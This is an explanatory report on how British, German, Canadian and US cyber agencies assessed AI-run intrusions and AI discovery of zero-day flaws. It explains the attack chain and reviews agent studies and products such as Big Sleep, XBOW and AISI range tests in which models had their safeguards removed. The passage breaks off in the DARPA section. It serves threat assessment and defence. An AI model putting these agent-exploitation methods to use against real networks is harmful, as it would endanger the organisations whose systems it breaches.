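# How national cyber agencies disagreed over AI-run intrusions and AI discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities

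## The two capabilities in dispute and the agencies that judged them

National cyber agencies are the government bodies that defend a country's computer networks and advise its companies on defending theirs. Since 2024, several have published judgements on two ways attackers might use artificial intelligence. The first is autonomous intrusion, in which AI carries out a break-in with little human direction. The second is the discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that have no fix and that the maker probably does not know about. The agencies have disagreed about whether either has already happened in any serious way, how soon to expect it, and whether anyone beyond a few well-funded governments could do it.

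Official papers often discuss the two capabilities together, but neither requires the other. An AI agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it plan and act over many steps, can enter a network with a stolen password without discovering a new flaw. Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A model can also find a zero-day in a program's source code without entering anyone's network.

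### The attack chain

An intrusion is a sequence of steps that specialists call the attack chain. It begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker researches the target and looks for ways in. The attacker then gains initial access, perhaps by tricking an employee into giving up a password (social engineering, most often by a deceptive email) or by attacking a flaw in a machine that faces the internet. This usually gives the attacker only an ordinary user's account or a single server, so the next step is to move from machine to machine and gain wider permissions along the way (lateral movement). The attacker can only then carry out the operation's goal, such as copying data out (exfiltration), encrypting it for ransom or shutting something down.

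Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rated AI's usefulness separately for each of these stages in its January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. That was sensible because a model that writes convincing emails may be no help after the attacker has broken in.

Several links in the chain can depend on software flaws. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system or process, and an exploit is the code or method that uses it to gain access or control. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a formal assessment of May 2025, says in its glossary that a zero-day becomes a "known" vulnerability once the vendor issues a fix. It stays dangerous on every machine that has not been updated. Known vulnerabilities are also easier to attack, because the disclosure shows attackers where to look. The NCSC wrote that the time between disclosure and exploitation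 had already shrunk to days. A forecast that AI will help attackers exploit known flaws is therefore much less bold than a forecast about zero-days.

### Degrees of autonomy

At the lowest degree, the AI advises a person on how to get past an obstacle, and the person does the work. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tested this kind of help with models from 2025, in an experiment where half the participants had AI tools. The AI group generally showed no statistically significant gain in completing whole attack chains.

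At the next level, the AI carries out parts of the operation under supervision. It might scan a network or try an exploit while a person chooses the target, checks the results and decides what to do next. At the highest level, the AI runs the whole attack end to end, and the person provides little more than an objective.

The middle degree covers a wide range, and much of the confusion is about it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) separates a person "in the loop", who approves each action, from a person "on the loop", who sets limits in advance and supervises, and attributes most disputes about human oversight to confusing the two. Observers could disagree about which term fits an operator who approves four decisions in an operation of several hundred steps.

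*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers a finer scale, adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from Level 0, no tools, to Level 5, a system that handles every security task in all conditions without a person. In June 2025 the paper described Level 5 as "aspirational" and placed most real tools in the middle of the scale. That placement soon became outdated. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable of their time), reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised a well-secured simulated network in every completed run, without human help. Level 5 demands more than that, but the result shows that AI can run a whole attack chain on a test network.

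### Why the whole chain is harder than its steps

If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*. Over 30 steps, 95% reliability per step gives about 21% overall, and 99% gives about 74%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to find the task length at which the success rate drops to a chosen level *s*. That length is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), and the last column here shows it for *s* = 50%.

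| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 30 steps | Steps before the chance falls to half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 4% | about 7 |
| 95% | 21% | about 14 |
| 99% | 74% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | about 693 |

Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible chain ten times longer. Thirty steps is a reasonable length to assume, since one of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for safe testing) has 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed this range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10. On the simple formula, per-step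 reliability has to rise only from about 96% to about 98% to produce that doubling.

Real agents depart from the formula's assumptions, most importantly because they can retry failed steps. If an agent notices a failure and gets one more independent try, a 95% step fails only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of completing all 30 steps rises from 21% to 93%. A person who catches and repairs half of the agent's failures raises the success rate of each step to 97.5% and that of the whole chain to about 47%. An attacker who is willing to break into any company can also start again elsewhere. At 21% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 91% chance of at least one success. Against a watchful defender, though, a failed try may raise an alarm and end the operation, and AISI pointed out that its range imposed no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts.

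A model can also make more mistakes when its input includes its own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a complete plan and all the facts they needed, and asked them only to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, partly because of this effect. Models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, and one of them, GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps.

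Researchers still disagree about how well the formula holds on realistic work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fitted results on a suite of software, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks. Under that model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a task has a 25% chance of finishing one twice as long. Ord revised this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), concluding that the failure rate probably falls as the task proceeds, which would make long chains easier than the table suggests. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replied that curves of success against task length cannot establish this, because some tasks are easier than others. Most successes on long tasks come from the easier ones, so the overall curve flattens even if the risk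 within each task stays constant or rises. The figures of 21% and 74% are therefore a first approximation and could be too high or too low.

### From a flaw to an attack

Finding a flaw is likewise different from exploiting it. A model that reads code and reports a weakness may be mistaken, or the weakness may be real but out of any attacker's reach. To prove it exploitable, someone has to build a method that gains access. AISI described a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' data, but only through a chain of five independent steps. A frontier model found the path for less than £150 in computing costs. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

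To use an exploit against a real target, an attacker also needs the victim to run the affected software in a configuration where the exploit works, and the defenders to miss the attack or respond too late. The attacker must still complete the other steps of the intrusion. By September 2026 software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, yet Martin reported that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This could mean that defenders were finding and fixing most of the new flaws, or that attacks were lagging behind or going unnoticed. Each patch also turns a zero-day into a known vulnerability, which attackers can try to exploit before owners install the update. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* warns that attackers will exploit newly found flaws at greater speed and scale.

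### The agencies

- The NCSC is Britain's technical authority on cyber security and part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ.
- ANSSI is France's national cybersecurity agency. On its page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* it lists the automation of attacks among the opportunities that AI creates for attackers.
- The BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, sets security standards and reports yearly on the state of IT security in the country.
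- ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, supports member states and publishes a regular survey of threats.
- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, protects US civilian government networks and works with the operators of critical infrastructure.
- The NSA, the National Security Agency, collects US signals intelligence and secures military and classified systems.
- The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and New Zealand's own NCSC each belong to their country's signals-intelligence agency.

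The British, American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand bodies work together within the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. All of them except CISA are part of intelligence agencies, while ANSSI, the BSI and ENISA are not. This presumably affects what evidence each can use, though outsiders cannot say by how much.

### What kind of statement it is

An agency can take much more care over some statements than others. In a formal assessment, the NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. British analysts must also meet the standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), under which they should separate judgements based on available information from those based only on assumptions. In its 2024 assessment, for example, the NCSC assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI and told readers to keep that assumption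 under review. The most recent assessment in the series, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028.

Formal British assessments use seven fixed terms for probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives their approximate ranges: remote chance (up to 5%), highly unlikely (10–20%), unlikely (25–35%), realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%), likely or probable (55–75%), highly likely (80–90%) and almost certain (95% and above).

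Analysts express likelihood in words because a number would look more precise than the evidence allows. They may add a confidence rating of high, moderate or low to show how sound and stable the basis for the judgement is. They can therefore judge an event highly likely but have low confidence in that judgement. The ranges are a British convention and do not apply to the word "likely" in a French or American paper.

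Blog posts use probability terms more loosely. Peter Haigh signed the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which appeared on the same day as AISI's December result. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the post as calling it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. On the official scale, "likely" starts at 55% and "possible" does not appear, so the phrase has no definite range.

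Speeches and public remarks can leave out the probability of a forecast. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, forecast that hackers "will" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale by 2028. Joint warnings are a poor place to look for differences between governments, because every government involved must accept the text. Five governments backed the Five Eyes statement of 22 June 2026, which *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, called rare.

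Even so, the formal assessment is not the best evidence on every point. Part of it is classified, so readers cannot check it the way they can check a blog post about a published test against the test report.

### Four questions

Much of the apparent disagreement shrinks once each statement is matched to the question it answers:

- Has anyone seen the capability in a real attack?
- Can an AI system do it in a test?
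- By when does the agency expect it?
- By whom: highly capable states, other states and organised criminals, or novices?

Britain's 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 was a forecast about timing, while the later French finding of no proven case concerned real attacks, so both could be correct. AISI's December 2026 result doesn't directly contradict either, because it came from a test in which AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no security team was watching the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) noted that a router fault also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Two agencies disagree in substance only when they give different answers to the same question, about the same degree of autonomy and at roughly the same date.

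## 2024: the first assessments reserve advanced uses for capable states

### Britain, January 2024

The NCSC published its first assessment of AI and the cyber threat on 24 January 2024, covering the next two years. It did not discuss AI systems running intrusions by themselves, and it mentioned zero-days only in a caveat. Readers have to infer its view of both capabilities from its forecasts for each stage of an attack and each type of attacker.

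The analysts forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, mostly by improving methods that attackers already used. Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, called the change "evolutionary not revolutionary" in the agency's press release. The analysts expected the largest gains in social engineering, because language models could already write convincing messages without the spelling and translation mistakes that give phishing away. They also expected AI to help attackers identify valuable items in stolen data.

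The central table rates the uplift, meaning the gain in capability from using AI, for three groups of attackers:

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing and other social engineering, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, but from a low base |
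| Tools (malware and exploits) | Realistic possibility of some uplift | Minimal | Moderate, but from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The ratings rise from "minimal" through "moderate" and plain "uplift" to "significant". They describe how much an attacker improves, so a novice could gain more than a professional and still be much less capable.

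The lateral movement row is the most relevant to autonomous intrusion, because an AI that cannot get from one machine to the next cannot run a whole attack. The NCSC expected AI to give almost no help there to any attacker. The tools row comes closest to covering zero-days. For highly capable states, it gives a slightly less than even chance of some uplift but, unlike the other cells, does not indicate how much. The text adds that AI would probably make vulnerability research and exploit development more efficient, but that both would still rely on human experts. Any limited gain would therefore be highly likely to go to attackers who were already skilled in this work. The NCSC thought it unlikely that anyone would achieve the more advanced uses before 2025.

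They gave three reasons for reserving those uses for well-resourced attackers.

- **Data.** AI could produce malware that slips past current security filters, they wrote, but only after training on good exploit data. They saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states held large enough collections of malware to do this. They also put the obstacles to scaling up automated reconnaissance, social engineering and malware down mainly to data.
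- **Expertise.** An attacker would need people who understood both AI and hacking.
- **Money.** Equipment and time came under this heading too.

Highly capable states were "almost certainly best placed" on all three counts. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) repeated that judgement late in the year.

However, the analysts saw a realistic possibility that these barriers would matter less over time as more sophisticated models spread. They were almost certain that capable criminal groups would sell AI tools to anyone who paid, and that stolen data would improve the training of later tools.

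The forecast also assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, because the analysts thought one could have large consequences for malware and zero-day exploit development. Their glossary defines transformative AI as AI that transforms society, and gives the example of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. A model could become very good at finding software flaws without coming near that, so the forecast could fail even if the assumption held.

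### Germany, April 2024

Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, answered both questions directly in *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?*, dated 23 April 2024. Journalists at the German technology site heise online had exclusive access to the study and quoted it at length in *BSI: AI enables "unprecedented quality" for phishing attacks*.

The BSI wrote that AI agents able to "independently compromise any infrastructure" did not exist and were unlikely to exist in the near future. It knew of no tool that automated every step from choosing a target to getting inside. AI could already help with parts of an attack, such as mapping a network and its likely weak points, though well-protected systems usually detected this. In the press release of 30 April, which the industry association Silicon Saxony reprinted as *BSI: How AI is changing the cyber threat landscape* (2024),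 "unlikely" became "highly unlikely", but the change may mean little because both phrases are translations. The words "any infrastructure" matter more, because an agent that could break into only badly defended companies would not have met that description.

The BSI also said that AI able to recognise and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities by itself did not yet exist. Language models could write simple malware, but the agency had found none that could write advanced, previously unknown malware without help.

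Its remarks on automated flaw-finding were more qualified. An analyst usually needs a program's source code. If the maker keeps the code secret, the analyst can try reverse engineering, which means working out from the finished program how it operates. Some projects had used a language model for part of this work, and the results varied greatly with how complex the code was and how well the maker had disguised it.

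The evidence for these conclusions was a survey of research and of AI tools that attackers could already obtain. Such a survey is a reasonable way to establish what criminals can download, but it is less reliable for what a foreign intelligence service might have built in secret. At most, it can support the conclusion that no such tools have been found. The BSI expected more projects and tools for fully automated attacks, but would not guess when they would get past the proof-of-concept stage.

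Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, stated an assumption much like Britain's, that there would be no significant breakthroughs in AI in the near future, "especially large language models". Hers is easier to violate, because an ordinary large jump in the quality of language models would be enough, even if it didn't transform society. By April 2026, after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, Plattner expected "upheavals" in how vulnerabilities are handled, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*.

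Heise online called the German study "strikingly less alarmist" than the British one. That is fair on ransomware, where the NCSC had warned of a growing threat. But the agencies hardly differed on AI-run intrusions and AI discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities. Both expected people to keep doing the difficult parts of an attack. The BSI based this on the tools that existed, while the NCSC based it on who had the means to build better ones.

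### Canada and the United States, autumn 2024

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) published its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* on 30 October 2024. The centre judged that AI was almost certainly lowering the barriers to entry for attackers and improving the quality, scale and precision of attacks. It also judged that technically skilled attackers would almost certainly try to misuse AI in new ways over the next two years, including by automating parts of the attack chain.

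"Almost certainly" means 90% to 99% on Canada's scale, but the forecast was safe because it covered only attempts, and only parts of the attack chain. The discussion of AI contains no judgement on full automation or on AI that finds zero-days. The analysts did single out well-resourced states, but for a different activity. They thought these states were very likely using AI to sift the bulk data they collect and to plan further operations from it.

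The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also assessed that states with newer hacking programmes were very likely using commercial vendors, contractors and exploit brokers to acquire capabilities they might not be able to develop themselves. It counted about 25,000 newly disclosed flaws in 2023, five times as many as in 2010, which would give plenty of material to anyone who could easily turn a published description into a working exploit.

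American statements from the year were less detailed. MeriTalk reported that the Department of Homeland Security, to which CISA belongs, expected generative AI to "incrementally enhance" attackers' ability to develop malware, vulnerability scanning and exploit tools in 2025. This is close to the British view that existing techniques would become more efficient, but it does not reserve advanced uses for capable states. According to CDO Magazine, the possible side effects listed in the annual threat assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2024), dated 5 February, include "AI-generated viruses". That does not show whether the intelligence community expected AI to run intrusions or discover zero-day vulnerabilities.

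### Experiments with known vulnerabilities

While the agencies were writing, a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign was running the best-known experiments on what language-model agents could do. In February 2024 it reported that agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could break into mock websites without being told what vulnerabilities they had. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed reference documents or detailed prompts, according to the summary in *Agentic AI Security* (2025). The sites were hacking-contest-style exercises, which the group later described as toy problems.

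The next experiment, reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), used 15 known vulnerabilities in real software, which the paper calls "one-day" vulnerabilities. Fourteen came from the CVE database, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, and one from an academic paper. They affected websites, Python packages and software for managing containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. The catalogue rated eight of them high or critical in severity. The researchers rebuilt each vulnerable system in an isolated environment and gave the agent a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, web search and the CVE description of the flaw. The agent took an action, read the result and chose its next action. Its code was 91 lines long.

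GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 96%. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. Nine other models, eight of them open-weight, exploited none. Two standard vulnerability scanners also exploited none, but they could not run on some of the software and do not carry out exploits by themselves.

Memorisation explains little of the result, because the agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. Web search complicates the result more, because an agent that can search may find exploit code that others have already published.

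When the researchers withheld the description, the agent's successes fell from 13 of the 15 flaws to one, or 7%. Fang and colleagues concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. But without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases and exploited only one of those five. Besides pointing to the flaw, the description must have helped the agent exploit it, presumably by giving enough detail about how the flaw worked.

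The agent also explored badly. It typically settled on one type of attack and tried variations of it without going back to consider others. It had more to search for without the description, yet it took only about 21 actions per run, compared with 24 when it had the description.

In June the same group tried to repair this weakness by dividing the work among several agents (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*). One agent explored the website and made a plan, another assigned tasks, and six specialists attempted particular types of attack. The revised version of the paper tests the team on 14 web flaws, again without giving it descriptions of them. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of single attempts. Its five-attempt rate was twice that of a lone GPT-4 agent without descriptions, but an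 agent that had the descriptions still did about 1.8 times as well as the team. Two open-weight models in the same team structure exploited none of the flaws.

If every flaw had been equally hard and every attempt independent, an 18% success rate per attempt would have meant exploiting 63% of the flaws within five attempts. The team managed 42%, which suggests that it could exploit some flaws fairly reliably and others hardly at all. For the earlier agent, when given descriptions of the flaws, the same calculation gives 92%, compared with an actual 87%.

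The title of the June paper has caused lasting confusion. Every flaw in the revised set had a public CVE entry, dated between February and May 2024. The flaws were new to the model because its training data ended earlier, and Zhu and colleagues define a zero-day as a flaw unknown to whoever runs the system. *AutoPentest* (2025) refers to "so-called" zero-days and notes that the term usually means flaws not publicly known. (It also gives a success rate of 53% on 15 flaws, presumably from an earlier version of the paper.) *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) wrongly describes the flaws as "unpublished, previously unknown".

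The researchers chose flaws that they could exploit by hand, so every target was certain to contain at least one, and they supplied details such as login accounts where an attack needed them. Someone looking for a real zero-day does not know whether there is anything to find. One run did give a small hint of discovery, when an agent exploited a flaw of the same type as the listed one but in a different part of the program.

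These experiments did not contradict the agencies. The BSI had said that no AI found and exploited zero-days by itself, and the experiments did not produce one that did. They also did not test an intrusion. The longest successful attack that Fang and colleagues describe took 100 actions, 70 of them spent navigating a complicated website, and completed one stage of the attack chain.

### The argument from data and expertise

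The NCSC made two claims in arguing that advanced uses of AI would be limited to a few states. The first was that highly capable states were better placed than anybody else. The second was that, up to 2025, only those who invested in AI, had the resources and expertise, and had good data would benefit from it in sophisticated attacks. Better AI could make the second claim false, but the first could hold despite almost any improvement, since an expert with a better tool is usually still ahead of a novice with the same tool.

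If good training data was the bottleneck, the first AI able to do advanced hacking would probably be a specialised system, trained on a private store of malware and exploits by an organisation that had spent years collecting them. Commercial chatbots would probably keep improving at phishing but lag behind on the technical work.

This would no longer hold if a general model became good at code. Such a model learns from public text and software, and finding a flaw largely means reading code and reasoning about it. The company that builds the model pays for the data, computing and AI expertise, and the attacker rents access to the result. The NCSC recognised that publicly available models already largely removed the need for attackers to build their own, "especially in low-sophistication operations" such as targeted phishing. It did not expect the same to happen in sophisticated operations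 within the two years its assessment covered.

The Illinois experiments were an early sign that it might. GPT-4 was a general-purpose product, and nobody had trained it on a secret malware collection for the purpose. An attempt cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per exploit at a 40% success rate. Fang and colleagues, who offered these figures only as rough estimates, put the cost of a human expert at $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. A saving of $16 would not interest an intelligence service much. Someone who could not write the exploit at all would gain a new capability, but only against systems whose owners had not installed the fix.

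*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) later made the same point more generally. It lists affordable access to competent pre-trained models among the reasons language models turned out unexpectedly good at penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to check a system's defences. The systems that completed AISI's simulated networks in 2026 were also general models from commercial developers. Training a frontier model did take enormous resources, but attackers could use one that someone else had trained, so the British argument about data was wrong about where the barrier stood.

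In 2024, an attacker who wanted these results still had to use GPT-4 through OpenAI, which could refuse requests or close accounts, because every open-weight model failed in both experiments. It increasingly mattered who had access to the best models and how long open-weight models would trail them.

The need for expertise is harder to judge. In the experiments, experts chose the targets, wrote the prompts, collected the reference documents and checked by hand whether each exploit had worked. An attacker without those skills might not have been able to tell a working exploit from a false report of success. The Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity* quotes the security researcher Thorsten Holz, who said in 2026 of turning a newly found flaw into a working attack that "in the past, specialists were required for this" and that agents were now taking over parts of the work. Specialists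 may therefore still have been needed for the rest, and evidence on what unskilled attackers could manage alone came only later.

The British forecast about timing held up better than the reasoning behind it. In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database program, but Google has more money and expertise than most governments, and its aim was defensive. The British assessment had put the chance that its barriers would weaken over time at slightly under 50 percent. It gave no date for this, and its forecast covered only the two years to January 2026.

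## 2025: Britain judges fully automated attacks unlikely by 2027

Britain's NCSC published a second forecast on 7 May 2025, the opening day of its annual conference, when its first still had eight months to run. The new assessment covered the period to 2027 and directly addressed both AI-run attacks and AI discovery of zero-days.

### The judgements

The table lists the forecasts that bear on the two capabilities, with the approximate probabilities that British analysts attach to each term.

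| Forecast | Term | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI tools make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027 | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| AI improves zero-day discovery and exploitation for skilled attackers who can fine-tune models or build their own | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Skilled attackers use AI automation to avoid detection and work at larger scale | Highly likely | 80–90% |
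| AI-enabled intrusion tools reach more states and non-state groups | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay as they are | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
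| Only highly capable states use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term | None given | – |

"Unlikely" therefore meant a chance of roughly one in four to one in three that somebody would develop a fully automated advanced attack in the period. The NCSC added that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". It gave no probability for this claim, which can't be more certain than the forecast it depends on.

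To count against the forecast, an attack had to be fully automated, end-to-end and advanced, but the glossary defines none of these terms. If an AI ran a whole break-in at a badly defended company, the NCSC could fairly reply that the attack was not advanced. The phrase "any infrastructure" made the German judgement of 2024 similarly hard to disprove. The British forecast's end date is also ambiguous, because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

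Many readers probably missed the passage, because neither the key judgements at the top of the assessment nor NCSC's press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, mentions full automation or zero-days. The release is also less careful about probability. The analysts saw "a risk" that AI developers would put fast releases ahead of security, and the press office changed this to "almost certainly".

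### How the forecasts fit together

The NCSC expected only a few highly capable states to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations, but it also expected AI tools to spread to many more, less capable attackers. It was almost certain that most of these groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on those models and on commercial AI tools for penetration testing, then sell the result as a service. Novices who bought it would improve, from a low base, at opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

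If the forecast about automation is right, this spread would do less harm. A novice who buys an AI tool would get help with some steps of an advanced attack but fail at those that still need a skilled person. With a tool that could run the whole attack, the novice wouldn't need that skill. The "unlikely" judgement therefore mattered for assessing the threat from anyone who might buy such a tool, as well as from the few attackers who might build one first.

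The zero-day forecast is consistent with the one about automation because the NCSC expected people and AI to share the work, which it called "human-machine teaming". It was almost certain that skilled attackers would keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and rapidly changing malware to avoid detection.

The zero-day forecast is less clear about which attackers it covers. "Skilled cyber actors" could include companies that sell hacking tools and the best criminal groups, but the ability to build "sovereign AI systems" suggests governments. The NCSC gave no probability for skilled attackers who rent a commercial model, an omission that turned out to be important.

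### What had changed since January 2024

The biggest change was in where the NCSC expected AI to matter most. In 2024 it had expected the largest gains in social engineering, but it now thought the most significant development would highly likely come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. In 2024 it had also seen only a realistic possibility (just under 50%) that AI would improve the malware and exploits of even highly capable states. In 2025 it thought AI was highly likely (80–90%) to improve skilled attackers' zero-day work. The two forecasts don't cover quite the same thing, but this is a large revision in 16 months.

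The analysts also dropped their assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, and warned instead that "technical surprise is likely". The second forecast's 25–35% chance of full automation should therefore already include the chance of a sudden jump in AI capability, so such a jump would no longer excuse a wrong forecast.

The NCSC had become more pessimistic about defence. In 2024 it wrote that defensive uses of AI would offset the threat, though how much needed more study. In 2025 it was almost certain that a divide would open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that did not. It was particularly worried about the computers that run industrial equipment, which often have weaker security.

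The analysts gave much the same reasons as before for expecting only capable states to manage the most advanced uses of AI, citing investment, training data and expertise. They conceded that the release of capable open-source models was likely making it easier to build similar models and specialised tools. They left out the 2024 table of attack stages, so readers can't tell whether they still expected AI to give almost no help with lateral movement.

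### How AI systems look for flaws

An AI flaw-finding system typically works in a loop. It reads the source code or, when it has none, studies how a website responds. It forms a hypothesis, for example that a program will fail if a file's stated length is greater than its actual length. It builds such a file, runs the program on it and checks for a crash or access it should not have. If nothing happens, it revises the hypothesis or moves on.

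Fuzzing, the older automated method, mostly works without a hypothesis. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code and alters those again. This requires no understanding of the program, but it works poorly when the program rejects any input that isn't well formed.

Testing matters more with a language model than with a fuzzer, because a model can generate a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist.

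### Big Sleep

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and its team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero, developed the Big Sleep agent together. Google Project Zero (2024) described the agent's first real-world find, an exploitable stack buffer underflow in the database program SQLite. In this type of flaw, a program reaches memory before the area set aside for its data. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day.

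A second SQLite flaw, which Google announced in July 2025, is more relevant to the dispute. According to Google's *A summer of security*, the agent found it after a lead from the company's threat intelligence team, and until then only attackers had known of it. The Hacker News (2025) gave its severity as 7.2 out of 10, which is high, though Google called it critical. The flaw affected every SQLite version before 3.50.2. An attacker who could already insert database commands into an application might have used it to make SQLite read past the end of an array.

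In this case, a defender's AI found a zero-day in time to stop attackers from making much use of it. But people had narrowed the search first, and the attackers had evidently found the flaw independently. The case is good evidence that AI helps experts find zero-days, but weaker evidence that it can find them unprompted.

### XBOW

XBOW is a start-up that sells automated penetration testing. In 2025 its system reached first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, a platform on which companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward (a bug bounty). XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company first tried the system on practice exercises and then on open-source projects, where the system could read the code. On HackerOne it had to attack live targets from outside, without access to their code.

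The agent could scan thousands of web applications at once, but HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of possible targets. The company therefore built software to score them, using signs such as login forms, the underlying technology and protective filters. It also grouped near-identical sites, since copies of one site tend to share flaws. When the agent found a possible flaw, a separate program called a validator tried to confirm it. For a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, the validator opened the page in a browser and checked whether the code ran.

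NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW advising people "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". Dolan-Gavitt credited the system's success to fixed checks that don't use a language model, although XBOW says a language model does part of the validation in some cases.

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. At the time of its account, the organisations running the programmes had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303, mostly without fixing them. They had marked 208 reports as duplicates and 209 as "informative", which usually means no action is needed. Another 36 were not applicable, and 158 were new or awaiting review. The company's statement that programme owners confirmed "every submission" as a real security issue doesn't fit these figures. Of the reports with a decision, about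 half had led to a fix or an acceptance. The share rises to 72% if the duplicates count as real flaws that someone else had reported first.

That is still a strong result against live systems. Programme owners rated 54 of the reports from the latest 90 days critical and 242 high. One find was a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access product from the security company Palo Alto Networks, which affected more than 2,000 hosts. Zero-days like this worry the agencies because one flaw opens many networks. Flaws in a single company's website were probably more common finds, but they threaten only that company.

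XBOW describes its system as needing no human input, but its staff helped determine which targets the rules allowed. They also reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne required. The agent did not need to continue after proving a flaw. XBOW's record therefore shows that AI could find ways into real systems in 2025, but not that it could carry out whole intrusions.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

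The third case gives the best measurements, because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built autonomous systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025. The organisers planted the flaws in real programs, mostly writing new ones modelled on old ones so that language models could not recall the answers from training.

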